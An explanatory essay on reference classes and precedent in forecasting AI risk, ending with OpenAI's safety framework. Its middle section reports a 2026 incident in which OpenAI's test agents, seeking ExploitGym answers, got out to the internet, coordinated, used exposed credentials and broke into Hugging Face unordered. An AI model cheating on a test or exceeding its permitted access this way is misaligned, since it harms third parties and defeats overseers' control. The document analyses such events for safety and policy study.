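Freitas-Groff defends this approach by citing a 1993 essay in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo recommended the outside view, which means forecasting from the results of similar past cases rather than the details of the case at hand. Kahneman had once helped design a school curriculum, which his team expected to finish in about two years but took eight to complete. After the team made its estimate, a colleague recalled that around 40 per cent of similar teams had given up and that the others had needed at least seven years.

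Engineers and governments now use this method for large projects. In 2004, planners in Edinburgh expected a tram line to cost £320 million. Consultants used overruns on earlier projects to calculate that a budget of £400 million had an 80 per cent chance of being enough. The line that opened in 2014 cost £628 million in 2004 prices. The outside view had raised the estimate, but not nearly enough, even with plenty of earlier projects to compare.

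In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the evidence about everyday plans but objected to how people used it in arguments about AI. He expected an AI that could improve itself to become far more capable very quickly. One critic had dismissed such ideas as belonging to the class "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson had grouped self-improving AI with the beginnings of farming and industry, which each greatly sped up growth, and predicted an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would contain the origin of life and the arrival of human designers in a world shaped by evolution.

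Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side answers the other's reference class with its own. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class. He was more worried that people were saying "Outside view!" to make their opponents stop offering arguments, as if studies of students' homework had shown that arguments about AI were worthless.

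Yudkowsky also proposed that a base rate is enough when the new case is as similar to the past cases as they are to one another, and much the same causes are at work in each. He compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. For example, a student who has repeatedly planned to finish assignments ten days early and finished one day early will probably do the same next time. Farming, industry and self-improving AI are much less alike, so he preferred to reason about causes and make only vague predictions.

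Hanson replied in the comments that he had put far more time than most people into engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments and could hardly be accused of ending the conversation. He thought the two views differed in degree, because everyone simplifies and the outside view relies on simpler categories whose value people already know. Yudkowsky suggested describing the past events without the labels and seeing how much they still seemed to imply about AI. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky should defend his own categories, "intelligence" and "self-improving", and look at how well other people had done with them.

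Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky that a base rate should start a discussion, not finish it. He concedes that his results leave plenty of room for reference class tennis. But he thinks some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. For example, anyone who puts the probability of extinction well above one half has to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals, or on something other than base rates.

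The barrel test is a sensible way to judge when someone can stop looking for other evidence, and none of Freitas-Groff's six classes passes it. But the test is harder to apply before the event. Hijackings before September 2001 looked like draws from one barrel, and the crews could not tell from past cases that the next hijackers were different. They would have needed to know what these men wanted, which is the kind of detail the outside view leaves out.

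In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view". He had heard it used for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for bias, and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people trusted these other methods because reference classes had done well in experiments. He wanted people to keep using reference classes, but to name the method they were using and to say "analogy" when the cases were few or only loosely similar. By that standard, his own argument from Cortés and Pizarro is an analogy, and so are most of Freitas-Groff's classes.

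One reviewer objected that people misuse many good words, including "truth", without anyone needing to ban them. Another reader still found the phrase useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo agreed that just asking people what they meant would be sensible, though he stood by the stronger version of his rule. The milder version seems good enough. Under it, the critic who dismissed self-improving AI as one more failed prophecy would have had to list the prophecies, which would have exposed the weakness of his argument.

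### Whether AI is too different for any class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no suitable reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. They grant that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a uniquely correct class. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20 per cent, a difference insurers can accept. Political events are harder to classify, but a forecaster in 2015 could still treat Greece's possible exit from the euro as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from a treaty. They think extinction by AI is much further from anything on record. Extinct animals and past industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters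 need to know.

No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to calculate how often larger ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory linking small AI failures to extinction, and skeptics think estimates of AI extinction risk need one.

This is a strong objection to treating 3.9 or 6.7 per cent as a measurement, but a weaker one to using the reference classes to test an argument. For example, the survival of most mammals is evidence against the claim that a more intelligent species always destroys the others, and this test doesn't require a probability of extinction.

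In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor place AI in a reference class with electricity and the internet when considering its wider effects. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, rather than something like a separate species. A normal technology can still be important, since electricity and the internet both changed the world. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its near future and advice on how to treat it.

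These positions are consistent, because a reference class can be good enough for forecasting how quickly businesses adopt AI and useless for forecasting extinction. But the prediction that people will stay in control concerns the same uncertainty for which, according to their earlier essay, past events provide no evidence. Electricity does not make plans, so nobody lost control of it in the relevant sense. Its history therefore supports the prediction only if AI stays similar in that respect, and critics of the "normal" label doubt that it will.

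*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is much harder to understand than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan described future systems that chief executives might consult on most of their big decisions. It seems strange to call such a system normal. The legal review site Jotwell views the label more favorably and expects even the misunderstandings it causes to be constructive.

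In 2026 some sceptics argued that "AI is different" is itself an evasion. Whenever someone cites a reassuring precedent, a believer in the danger can imagine a system powerful enough to be an exception. If someone points out that factories take years to build, for example, the believer can reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI will find a way around the delay. Because nobody has specified the future system, believers can suppose that it differs from past technologies in whatever way they need, and no evidence about present systems can count against their argument. The sceptics added that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, with all the archives open to them, so predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

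A defender replied that history is a good guide to how quickly a technology spreads but a poor one to what it can do. Telephones and television did not take over all mental work because they had no means of doing so. AI has an obvious means, so their history is weak evidence about whether AI will.

The defender's reply works because it names a difference specific enough to check and explains why it matters. The FAA could have made a similar argument about al Qaeda's hijackers, who had nowhere to land and negotiate. Sceptics are right that "It will be intelligent enough to find a way" is too vague to check. Their argument that claims of this kind usually turn out wrong is weaker, because it relies on another base rate. Someone who remembers the dotcom boom will calculate that rate from different cases than someone who remembers the atomic bomb. The objection to vagueness also applies to anyone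 who rejects every estimate of AI risk because extinction by AI is unlike anything before it.

### Averaging the classes

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes might use all of them and average the results. Freitas-Groff gave them equal weight by default, reduced the weight of estimates that largely repeated one another, and then adjusted for how informative each class seemed. New species got the most weight, followed by known extinction threats, and the others got far less. For extinction within fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 3.75 per cent, more than 100 times the geometric mean of 0.032 per cent.

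The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by their number. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), then multiplies the odds for all *n* classes together and takes the *n*th root. Suppose one class gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster and another gives 0.001 per cent. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is about 5 per cent and the geometric mean about 0.1 per cent. If the first class gets only a tenth of the weight, the arithmetic mean falls about fivefold, to 1 per cent, while the geometric mean falls about fortyfold, to 0.0025 per cent.

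If one of the two classes is correct and the forecaster has no idea which, the overall chance is the arithmetic mean, by the rules of probability. The geometric mean makes more sense if both figures are attempts to measure the same quantity, with errors that multiply the true value by some factor. Freitas-Groff's classes are hard to fit into either case, because recalled cars and extinct mammoths don't give two measurements of one quantity, and it would be odd to say that one of them must be the correct class for AI. Another problem with the geometric mean is that a single estimate of zero makes the whole result zero. Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest estimate, which avoids the problem but has no other justification.

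In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 per cent. Bates emphasises the choice of average, warning that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. A few very dangerous possibilities can dominate an arithmetic mean even if most possibilities are fairly safe. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant who preferred the geometric mean of odds acknowledged a reasonable argument for the arithmetic mean too.

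Bates is right that a mean of 5 per cent may not match the risk in either of the situations it averages. But a government that must act before it knows which situation it is in still has to weigh the dangerous one by its probability, as the arithmetic mean does. The distinction would matter more if the government could find out first, because it could then save its money if the risk was small.

Averaging people's forecasts instead of classes has similar problems. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Averaging cancels errors that point in different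 directions, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these forecasters share a bias towards high estimates, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting.

### Declining to give a number

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* recommends that people stop stating a probability of AI catastrophe. It contrasts such figures with John Graunt's 1662 estimate, drawn from parish records, that 36 in 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check Graunt's figure against the next year's burials. Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity range from 0 to 99 per cent, and only the catastrophe itself could show which are wrong. The essay draws on Hájek's argument that every interpretation of probability needs a reference class, so calling the number a personal degree of belief does not remove the need for one.

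A forecaster's past success is not much help either in judging their estimate of a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Under a standard scoring rule, they would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95 per cent chance of scoring better.

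Individual estimates can also change quickly. Liam Robins, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), reports a figure about five times the 3.38 per cent he had published a little over a year earlier. No invention had caused human extinction by either date, so Freitas-Groff's formula would have given nearly the same result both times, and its base rate does not explain why Robins changed his mind. The size of the change also suggests that two decimal places overstate the precision of his estimates.

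People who defend numerical estimates of AI risk reply that words are no more precise. Two people who say they are "worried about AI" may not notice that one means a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in 2. Asking them for numbers reveals the disagreement, even if the estimates shouldn't be trusted beyond the first digit. People who give a number can also specify whether "doom" means extinction or something milder, and over what period.

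*Not Even Wrong* points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap, reversible measures, and set thresholds for doing more. But judging whether a measure is cheap means comparing its cost with the harm it would avoid, which requires a rough probability. Suppose a government values the loss from extinction at $100 trillion, and a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk. If the programme costs $1 billion, it is worth the money whenever the risk is at least 1 in 10,000. That is the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range, so the government can go ahead without choosing a reference class. If the programme costs $1 trillion, the risk must be at least 1 in 10. Freitas-Groff's estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, so the decision depends on which reference class the government chooses.

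Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against burdensome policies like the second one. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. People may not need to agree about what AI resembles to support less burdensome precautions. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, list measures that both camps support, although *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's research group, predicts much faster and more dangerous progress. The measures include independent audits of AI developers and keeping AI systems from running critical infrastructure on their own.

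## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: called both unprecedented and mundane

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident," but a security analyst wrote in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that "the techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not."

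### Dates, scale and disclosures

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the most its models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a research model that it never meant to release. Each ran as many separate agents, which are copies that can use software tools and work through a task by themselves. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, some agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

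The agents first reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July, before anyone knew whose models were responsible. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events over a weekend. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

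Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. Basu (2026) summarises their findings in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Out of tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 found one another and about 700 joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators had six days, examined only part of the episode and relied on AI tools that sometimes made mistakes.

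### Two verdicts on the same facts

OpenAI and the SANS analyst largely agree on the facts, partly because the analyst took them from the two companies' announcements. Both describe models that found previously unknown software flaws, used credentials that people had left exposed, and attacked another company without being told to. Hugging Face's own verdict combines OpenAI's and the analyst's. It called the attack "different from anything we had handled before" because an AI system had carried it out from start to finish, but added that the industry had been forecasting such an attack.

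In its August report, OpenAI moved closer to the analyst's view. It called the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization," but acknowledged that such collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions." The analyst had already written that AI was changing the speed, scale and cost of attacks but "not rewriting their physics."

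OpenAI and the analyst differ mainly in what they wanted to know. OpenAI was reporting what its models could do. The analyst was giving people who defend networks long-standing advice to isolate anything that runs untrusted code and limit what a stolen credential can open. The attack was therefore novel as evidence of what AI agents can do, but called for familiar defences. OpenAI's safety framework gives precedent a formal role in its capability thresholds, but the July statement used "unprecedented" without defining it.

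The analyst also suspected OpenAI of advertising, since a story about a model that escapes and hacks a partner makes the model look powerful. The outside investigation later supported the main facts, but a company can report an event accurately and still choose the description that flatters its product.

"Mundane" probably undersells the skill involved, because techniques that are easy to recognise can still be hard to find. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that the agent was sophisticated enough to make his company suspect a leading AI lab. The analyst thought the models' skill limited, because the strongest ones solved only 10 to 20 per cent of the tasks on benchmarks such as ExploitGym. By OpenAI's count, however, models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once, so a model that usually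 fails can still succeed somewhere when thousands of copies try.

### Five descriptions of the break-in

The table describes the attack in five ways and lists the precedents for each.

| Aspect | Description | Earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Type of move | An intruder uses exposed credentials and unknown software flaws | Very many |
| Sequence | The intruder gets in, gains more control, spreads to other machines and copies data | Very many |
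| Operator | AI agents carry out an attack that no person ordered | None publicly known |
| Motive | An AI system cheats to do better on a test | Many, though few outside the test itself |
| Speed | An intrusion that would take a skilled person weeks takes hours | Few, though simpler programs have spread faster |

Even the newest moves were of a familiar kind. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so each one is new, but attackers have used zero-days for decades. Elastic, which sells security software, wrote "The path was familiar" and said that its existing rules already covered these types of behaviour. Elastic is a vendor judging after the event, and having rules for a type of behaviour does not guarantee that a defender will notice every instance.

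The operator is harder to classify. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasts the attack with earlier ones in which hackers used AI for single tasks, such as writing phishing emails. But in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic had reported a spying campaign in which hackers used its Claude Code tool to carry out many stages of their intrusions. That campaign is a precedent for AI agents carrying out most of an attack, but not for AI agents attacking without a person having decided on it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the Hugging Face case "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack," which is defensible only if "autonomous" means that no person decided on the attack.

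There are much older precedents if the category includes any attack in which nobody directs each step, whether or not the attacker is an AI. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, disabled thousands of machines without further instructions from its author. The worm could only follow the instructions its author had written, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out what to do as they went.

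Any claim that the break-in was the first of its kind also depends on what others have disclosed. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. If any of those cases happened before July, the Hugging Face break-in was only the first that anyone announced.

The motive has a long history under the name reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on the incident, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which all five leading models tried to cheat on hacking tasks, at rates of 8 to 14 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than the intended target in about half of its cheating runs. Cheating therefore had precedents, even when it involved attacking the wrong system, but breaking into another company to do it was new.

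Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that the models did in hours what would take a human hacker weeks. By OpenAI's account, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They took five days counting from their first contact with the internet. They also worked in parallel, so the attack was fast in elapsed time but not necessarily in total effort. If 700 agents had each worked for 13 hours, that would be 9,100 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person.

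Defenders have to judge a break-in by its speed. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. An alert that waits until Monday may be soon enough to stop an intruder who needs a month, but not one who needs a weekend. Speed alone is not new either, since the Slammer worm of 2003 infected most vulnerable computers in about ten minutes. Like the September 11 attacks, the break-in belonged to several classes that each had many earlier members, but no earlier event belonged to all of them.

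OpenAI's most useful precedents were a few weeks old and in its own records. In May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. Agents in an unrelated run that month had used Hugging Face credentials they found exposed online. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity by agents in an ExploitGym test, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that on 20 July OpenAI described another model that had escaped a test and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI has reported no precedent in these records for models under test breaking into another company, but it had recorded models under test getting out and using other people's credentials, and that precedent was specific enough to act on.

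### A standard catalogue of attacks

Computer security has an agreed set of levels for describing attacks. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, started a catalogue called ATT&CK in 2013 to record how attackers behave inside computer networks. The table gives the definitions in MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, with simplified examples. The counts come from MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October and are for the part of the catalogue that covers organisations' networks.

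| Level | What it describes | Example | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Why the attacker takes a step | To obtain credentials | 15 |
| Technique | How the attacker does it | By copying credentials that the computer has stored | 227 |
| Sub-technique | A more specific way of doing it | By copying them from one particular store in Windows | 479 |
| Procedure | What an attacker actually did | One group's use of a certain tool on a victim's machine | No fixed number |

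Nearly every attack is familiar at the top level, where 15 tactics cover most of what an intruder could want to do next. These are goals such as getting in, staying hidden and stealing data, and they hardly change from year to year. The bottom level describes procedures, which can include the tool, the settings and the victim's particular set-up, so nearly every attack is unique there.

At the middle levels, the answer is mixed. Each technique in an attack may be common even though nobody has used that combination before. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of malicious users of Anthropic's models, found that the median was 16 techniques per user. There are more than a trillion trillion ways to choose 16 techniques from 227, ignoring order. Whether a plan made of familiar steps is itself familiar is a separate question, which experiments on planning puzzles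 address more directly.

MITRE chose the middle levels because a technique is specific enough to match with a way of detecting or blocking it. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the catalogue with the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into a few ordered phases. These phases are too general for a defender to know which actions to look for. Databases of software flaws are precise, but they leave out when and why an attacker would use each flaw. Describing a threat at the level where a defender can act also worked well for the crews of hijacked planes, though MITRE does it in advance and for everyone.

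MITRE uses the same reasoning to decide what counts as a new technique. Strom and colleagues ask, among other things, whether attackers carry out a newly reported behaviour differently from known ones and whether defenders would have to detect or stop it differently. If not, it usually goes under an existing heading. SQL injection, for example, makes a website's database run an attacker's commands. It has many variants, but much the same defences work against all of them, so MITRE treats it as one way of exploiting public-facing software rather than as a separate technique. Strom and colleagues admit that the process is "as much of an art as it is a science."

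### Letting the catalogue decide

One could call an attack precedented if the standard catalogue already has an entry for it. One advantage is that the people who write the entries usually have no stake in a later dispute. OpenAI and the SANS analyst could both look up the moves made at Hugging Face and should get similar answers, whereas lawyers arguing over a reference class in court have no such list.

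But the rule also requires choosing a level of the catalogue, because an attack can be old at one of the four levels and new at the next. Familiarity at the level of techniques can also mislead. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a case study in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques hid gaps in the coverage of particular ways to carry them out. In an example from Strom and colleagues, a defender may watch for one command that displays a computer's network settings and count the technique as covered, but an attacker can still get the same information with another command.

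The catalogue also defines techniques without specifying who or what uses them. MITRE keeps separate records of known hacking groups, and Strom and colleagues advise against identifying a group by its techniques alone, because many groups share them. This suits defenders, since a stolen password works equally well for a spy, a thief or an AI agent. But a list of techniques makes the Hugging Face attack look ordinary, because it omits what carried out the attack, the one feature that OpenAI and the SANS analyst both considered new. The list also omits speed and any motive beyond the immediate goal.

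Guru and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, found this gap in data from before the Hugging Face attack. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted an ATT&CK category, but ATT&CK had no category for an AI agent that runs a whole attack or decides for itself where to go next. The spying campaign of November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, even though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk.

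The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts detailed enough to map onto ATT&CK, and sorting actions into a fixed list of categories is a poor way to discover actions missing from it. Their risk score also counts how much the AI contributed, so a highly automated attack was likely to score much higher than its number of techniques alone would suggest. The gap itself does not depend on these figures, because anyone can check which entries exist.

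MITRE has begun to fill this gap. The October 2026 edition added some techniques that involve AI, along with a record of an AI-assisted attack on Mexican government systems. The catalogue's top level changes too. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April split the tactic of evading defences into one for hiding and one for disabling them. Before 2019, the catalogue had no tactic for attacks meant to destroy or alter data, although hackers had been wiping companies' disks for years. A missing entry may therefore mean only that nobody has written it yet, and an attack that looks new under one edition can have a precedent listed in the next.

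### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, which draws on Binance's report of 3 November, attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. The operation began in June. The hackers got into two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, and eventually drained the money through a third engineer's computer.

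Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that nearly every step was classic and that "None of it required a model." He made an exception for 20 October, when the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Segal said the new element was the victim's use of AI rather than the attacker's.

The two incidents were new in different ways, though news reports could easily label both "AI hacking." At Hugging Face, the intruders were AI agents, and no person had planned a crime. At Binance, people with an ordinary motive spent months preparing and then misused one of the victim's tools. Faster alerts might do little about a patient intruder who behaves like an employee.

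The novelty Segal sees also disappears under a slightly broader description, because intruders have long used victims' own administrative software against them. MITRE's test for a new technique helps decide whether the theft needs a separate class. If a company can protect an AI tool by limiting its permissions, as it would for any other program, the theft belongs in the old class. If hackers can instruct the tool to misuse permissions it needs for its work, defenders need an additional precaution, so a separate class makes sense.

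Segal's practical advice concerns the old steps. He recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He thinks this would defeat the fake interview even if the engineer never became suspicious. The most useful precaution may therefore target a part of the attack that isn't new.

### Asking a language model what is new

ATT&CK covers only computer attacks. To judge whether other plans and ideas are novel, people increasingly ask a language model. For example, researchers who build systems to generate scientific ideas often use a second model to score their novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such scores stay the same when the instructions change.

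Sternlicht and colleagues started with papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and their expert reviews. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and it was among the top tenth of papers in its area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. The researchers also had an older language model generate ideas without access to the literature, and assumed these were less novel than the best papers. A computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources preferred the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that the strongest AI judge had got wrong.

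The judges were six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, chosen because their training had ended before the conference's submission deadline. In one format, a judge classified a single idea as novel or not. In another, it picked the more novel of two ideas. It compared each pair six times, with the order swapped in half of the runs, and the majority choice became the verdict. An even split counted as a tie.

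The largest effect came from a small change of wording. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel. On pairs that included a generated idea, leaving out the reviewers lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50 per cent, and changed its verdict on 55.8 per cent of the pairs. The verdicts are inconsistent even if some of the labels are wrong, because two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

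Almost all the changes were from right to wrong. If 55.8 per cent of the verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 52.6 points, at most 1.6 per cent of the verdicts went from wrong to right. Random guessing would have corrected many more. A more likely explanation is that the wording changed what the judge counted as novel. Conference reviewers have a standard for novelty, and when the wording didn't mention them, the judge had to use its own.

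The same change of wording affected other judges differently. When both ideas came from human authors, it shifted the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 21 points and that of GPT-5.4 by only about 7. Tests on human papers alone would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge, which it was not on generated ideas.

Giving the judges related papers helped less than one might expect, and the failures look like the reference-class problem. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the extra papers turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one case, a judge first rated an idea novel because it combined two concepts. After being given a separate paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients." In another, the judge first called an idea a combination of known components, but rated the overall synthesis new after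 being given the papers. The first judge had switched from assessing the whole idea to assessing its parts, and the second had done the reverse, although neither idea had changed.

Rewriting each idea as a purpose and a mechanism had a smaller effect. When judges assessed one idea at a time, the rewriting changed their scores by at most 8.2 points, and for four of the six judges the change was too small to distinguish from chance. But the rewriting was meant to preserve each idea's content, so it did not test the effect of a coarser description. It also did not make the judges more consistent, and some changes of prompt altered more than two-thirds of their verdicts on the rewritten ideas.

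These results are a good reason not to rely on one answer from one prompt when asking a model whether something is unprecedented. However, they come from judgments of research ideas, and a model might be more or less consistent when judging a plan for a break-in. Newer models may also do better, although a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points below the older Claude Opus 4.6.

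The study does not show that people are more consistent. Sternlicht and colleagues excluded papers if any two reviewers took opposite sides on their originality, which removed the cases where people would be most likely to waver. The professor saw each pair once, with one set of instructions. A fair comparison would give the same pairs to two groups of experts and tell only one group that reviewers had already judged them. The conflicting verdicts on the Hugging Face attack suggest that people's answers would change too, but don't show how often.

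## Rules that depend on there being no precedent: OpenAI's safety framework and US qualified immunity

Some rules depend on whether something has happened before. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model that could cause harm in an unprecedented way needs stricter safeguards than one that makes familiar harms more likely. Under the American doctrine of qualified immunity, an official who violates someone's rights usually pays no damages unless earlier cases had made clear that such conduct was unlawful. In both, the result can depend on how broadly the harm or conduct is described.

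### High, Critical and net new

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A capability is High if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm, and Critical if there is a real chance that it would create a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent." A threat vector is a way that harm could happen. A model with a High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development.

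The definition of Critical doesn't specify how broadly to describe a threat. A virus designed by an AI system has no precedent if the description includes its designer, but it has many if it is described only as a disease that kills many people. The word "ready" seems to exclude remote precedents, but the definition doesn't explain how remote they must be. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), omits the word and refers to "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm."

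The framework is more precise about which capabilities to track. Among other things, the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it, as described, with existing tools but without frontier AI. The framework suggests the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A change in the harm's scale, in who could cause it or in what it would cost is enough to make it new. The test therefore depends on what people could have done, not on what they had done. The table applies it to three attacks, ignoring the separate requirement that the harm be severe.

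| Attack | Earlier case | Possible with 2021 tools | Net new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled team of hackers cuts off electricity to part of a country | Yes, in Ukraine in 2015 | Yes | No |
| A similar team does this to one particular country on its national holiday | None | Yes | No |
| An amateur with $500 does what the team did | None | No | Yes |

Adding the holiday makes the attack unprecedented but not net new, because the attackers need nothing they lacked in 2021. The test therefore excludes much of the trivial novelty that comes from adding detail. But the result still depends on how the attack is described, and the framework doesn't specify how large a change must be to count. If an attack that cost $1 million in 2021 now costs $990,000, it is net new on a literal reading.

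A fixed year also stops each model from serving as the precedent for the next. Suppose every new model cuts the cost of an attack by 30 per cent. No single step looks dramatic, but after six models the cost has fallen by 88 per cent. OpenAI does allow one kind of precedent. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

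Under OpenAI's framework, a harm can be net new even when the threat behind it is already known. Every tracked category must involve a net new harm, yet a High model only increases existing risks. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The novice's success would be the net new harm. A model can also be Critical without producing a new threat, for example if it could make an already regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help.

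OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to comply with Californian and European law, repeats the Critical wording for cybersecurity almost exactly in its highest tier. Its tier descriptions do not mention precedent, but they place some models with "technical novelty" in the middle tier, so novelty alone is not enough for the highest.

On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed the plan the same day. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In the meantime, OpenAI had rated Astra using the April 2025 thresholds.

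### How Astra became Critical

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

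On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model. The paper stated both tests but did not specify which one Astra might meet. The possibility of a Critical rating was enough for OpenAI to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

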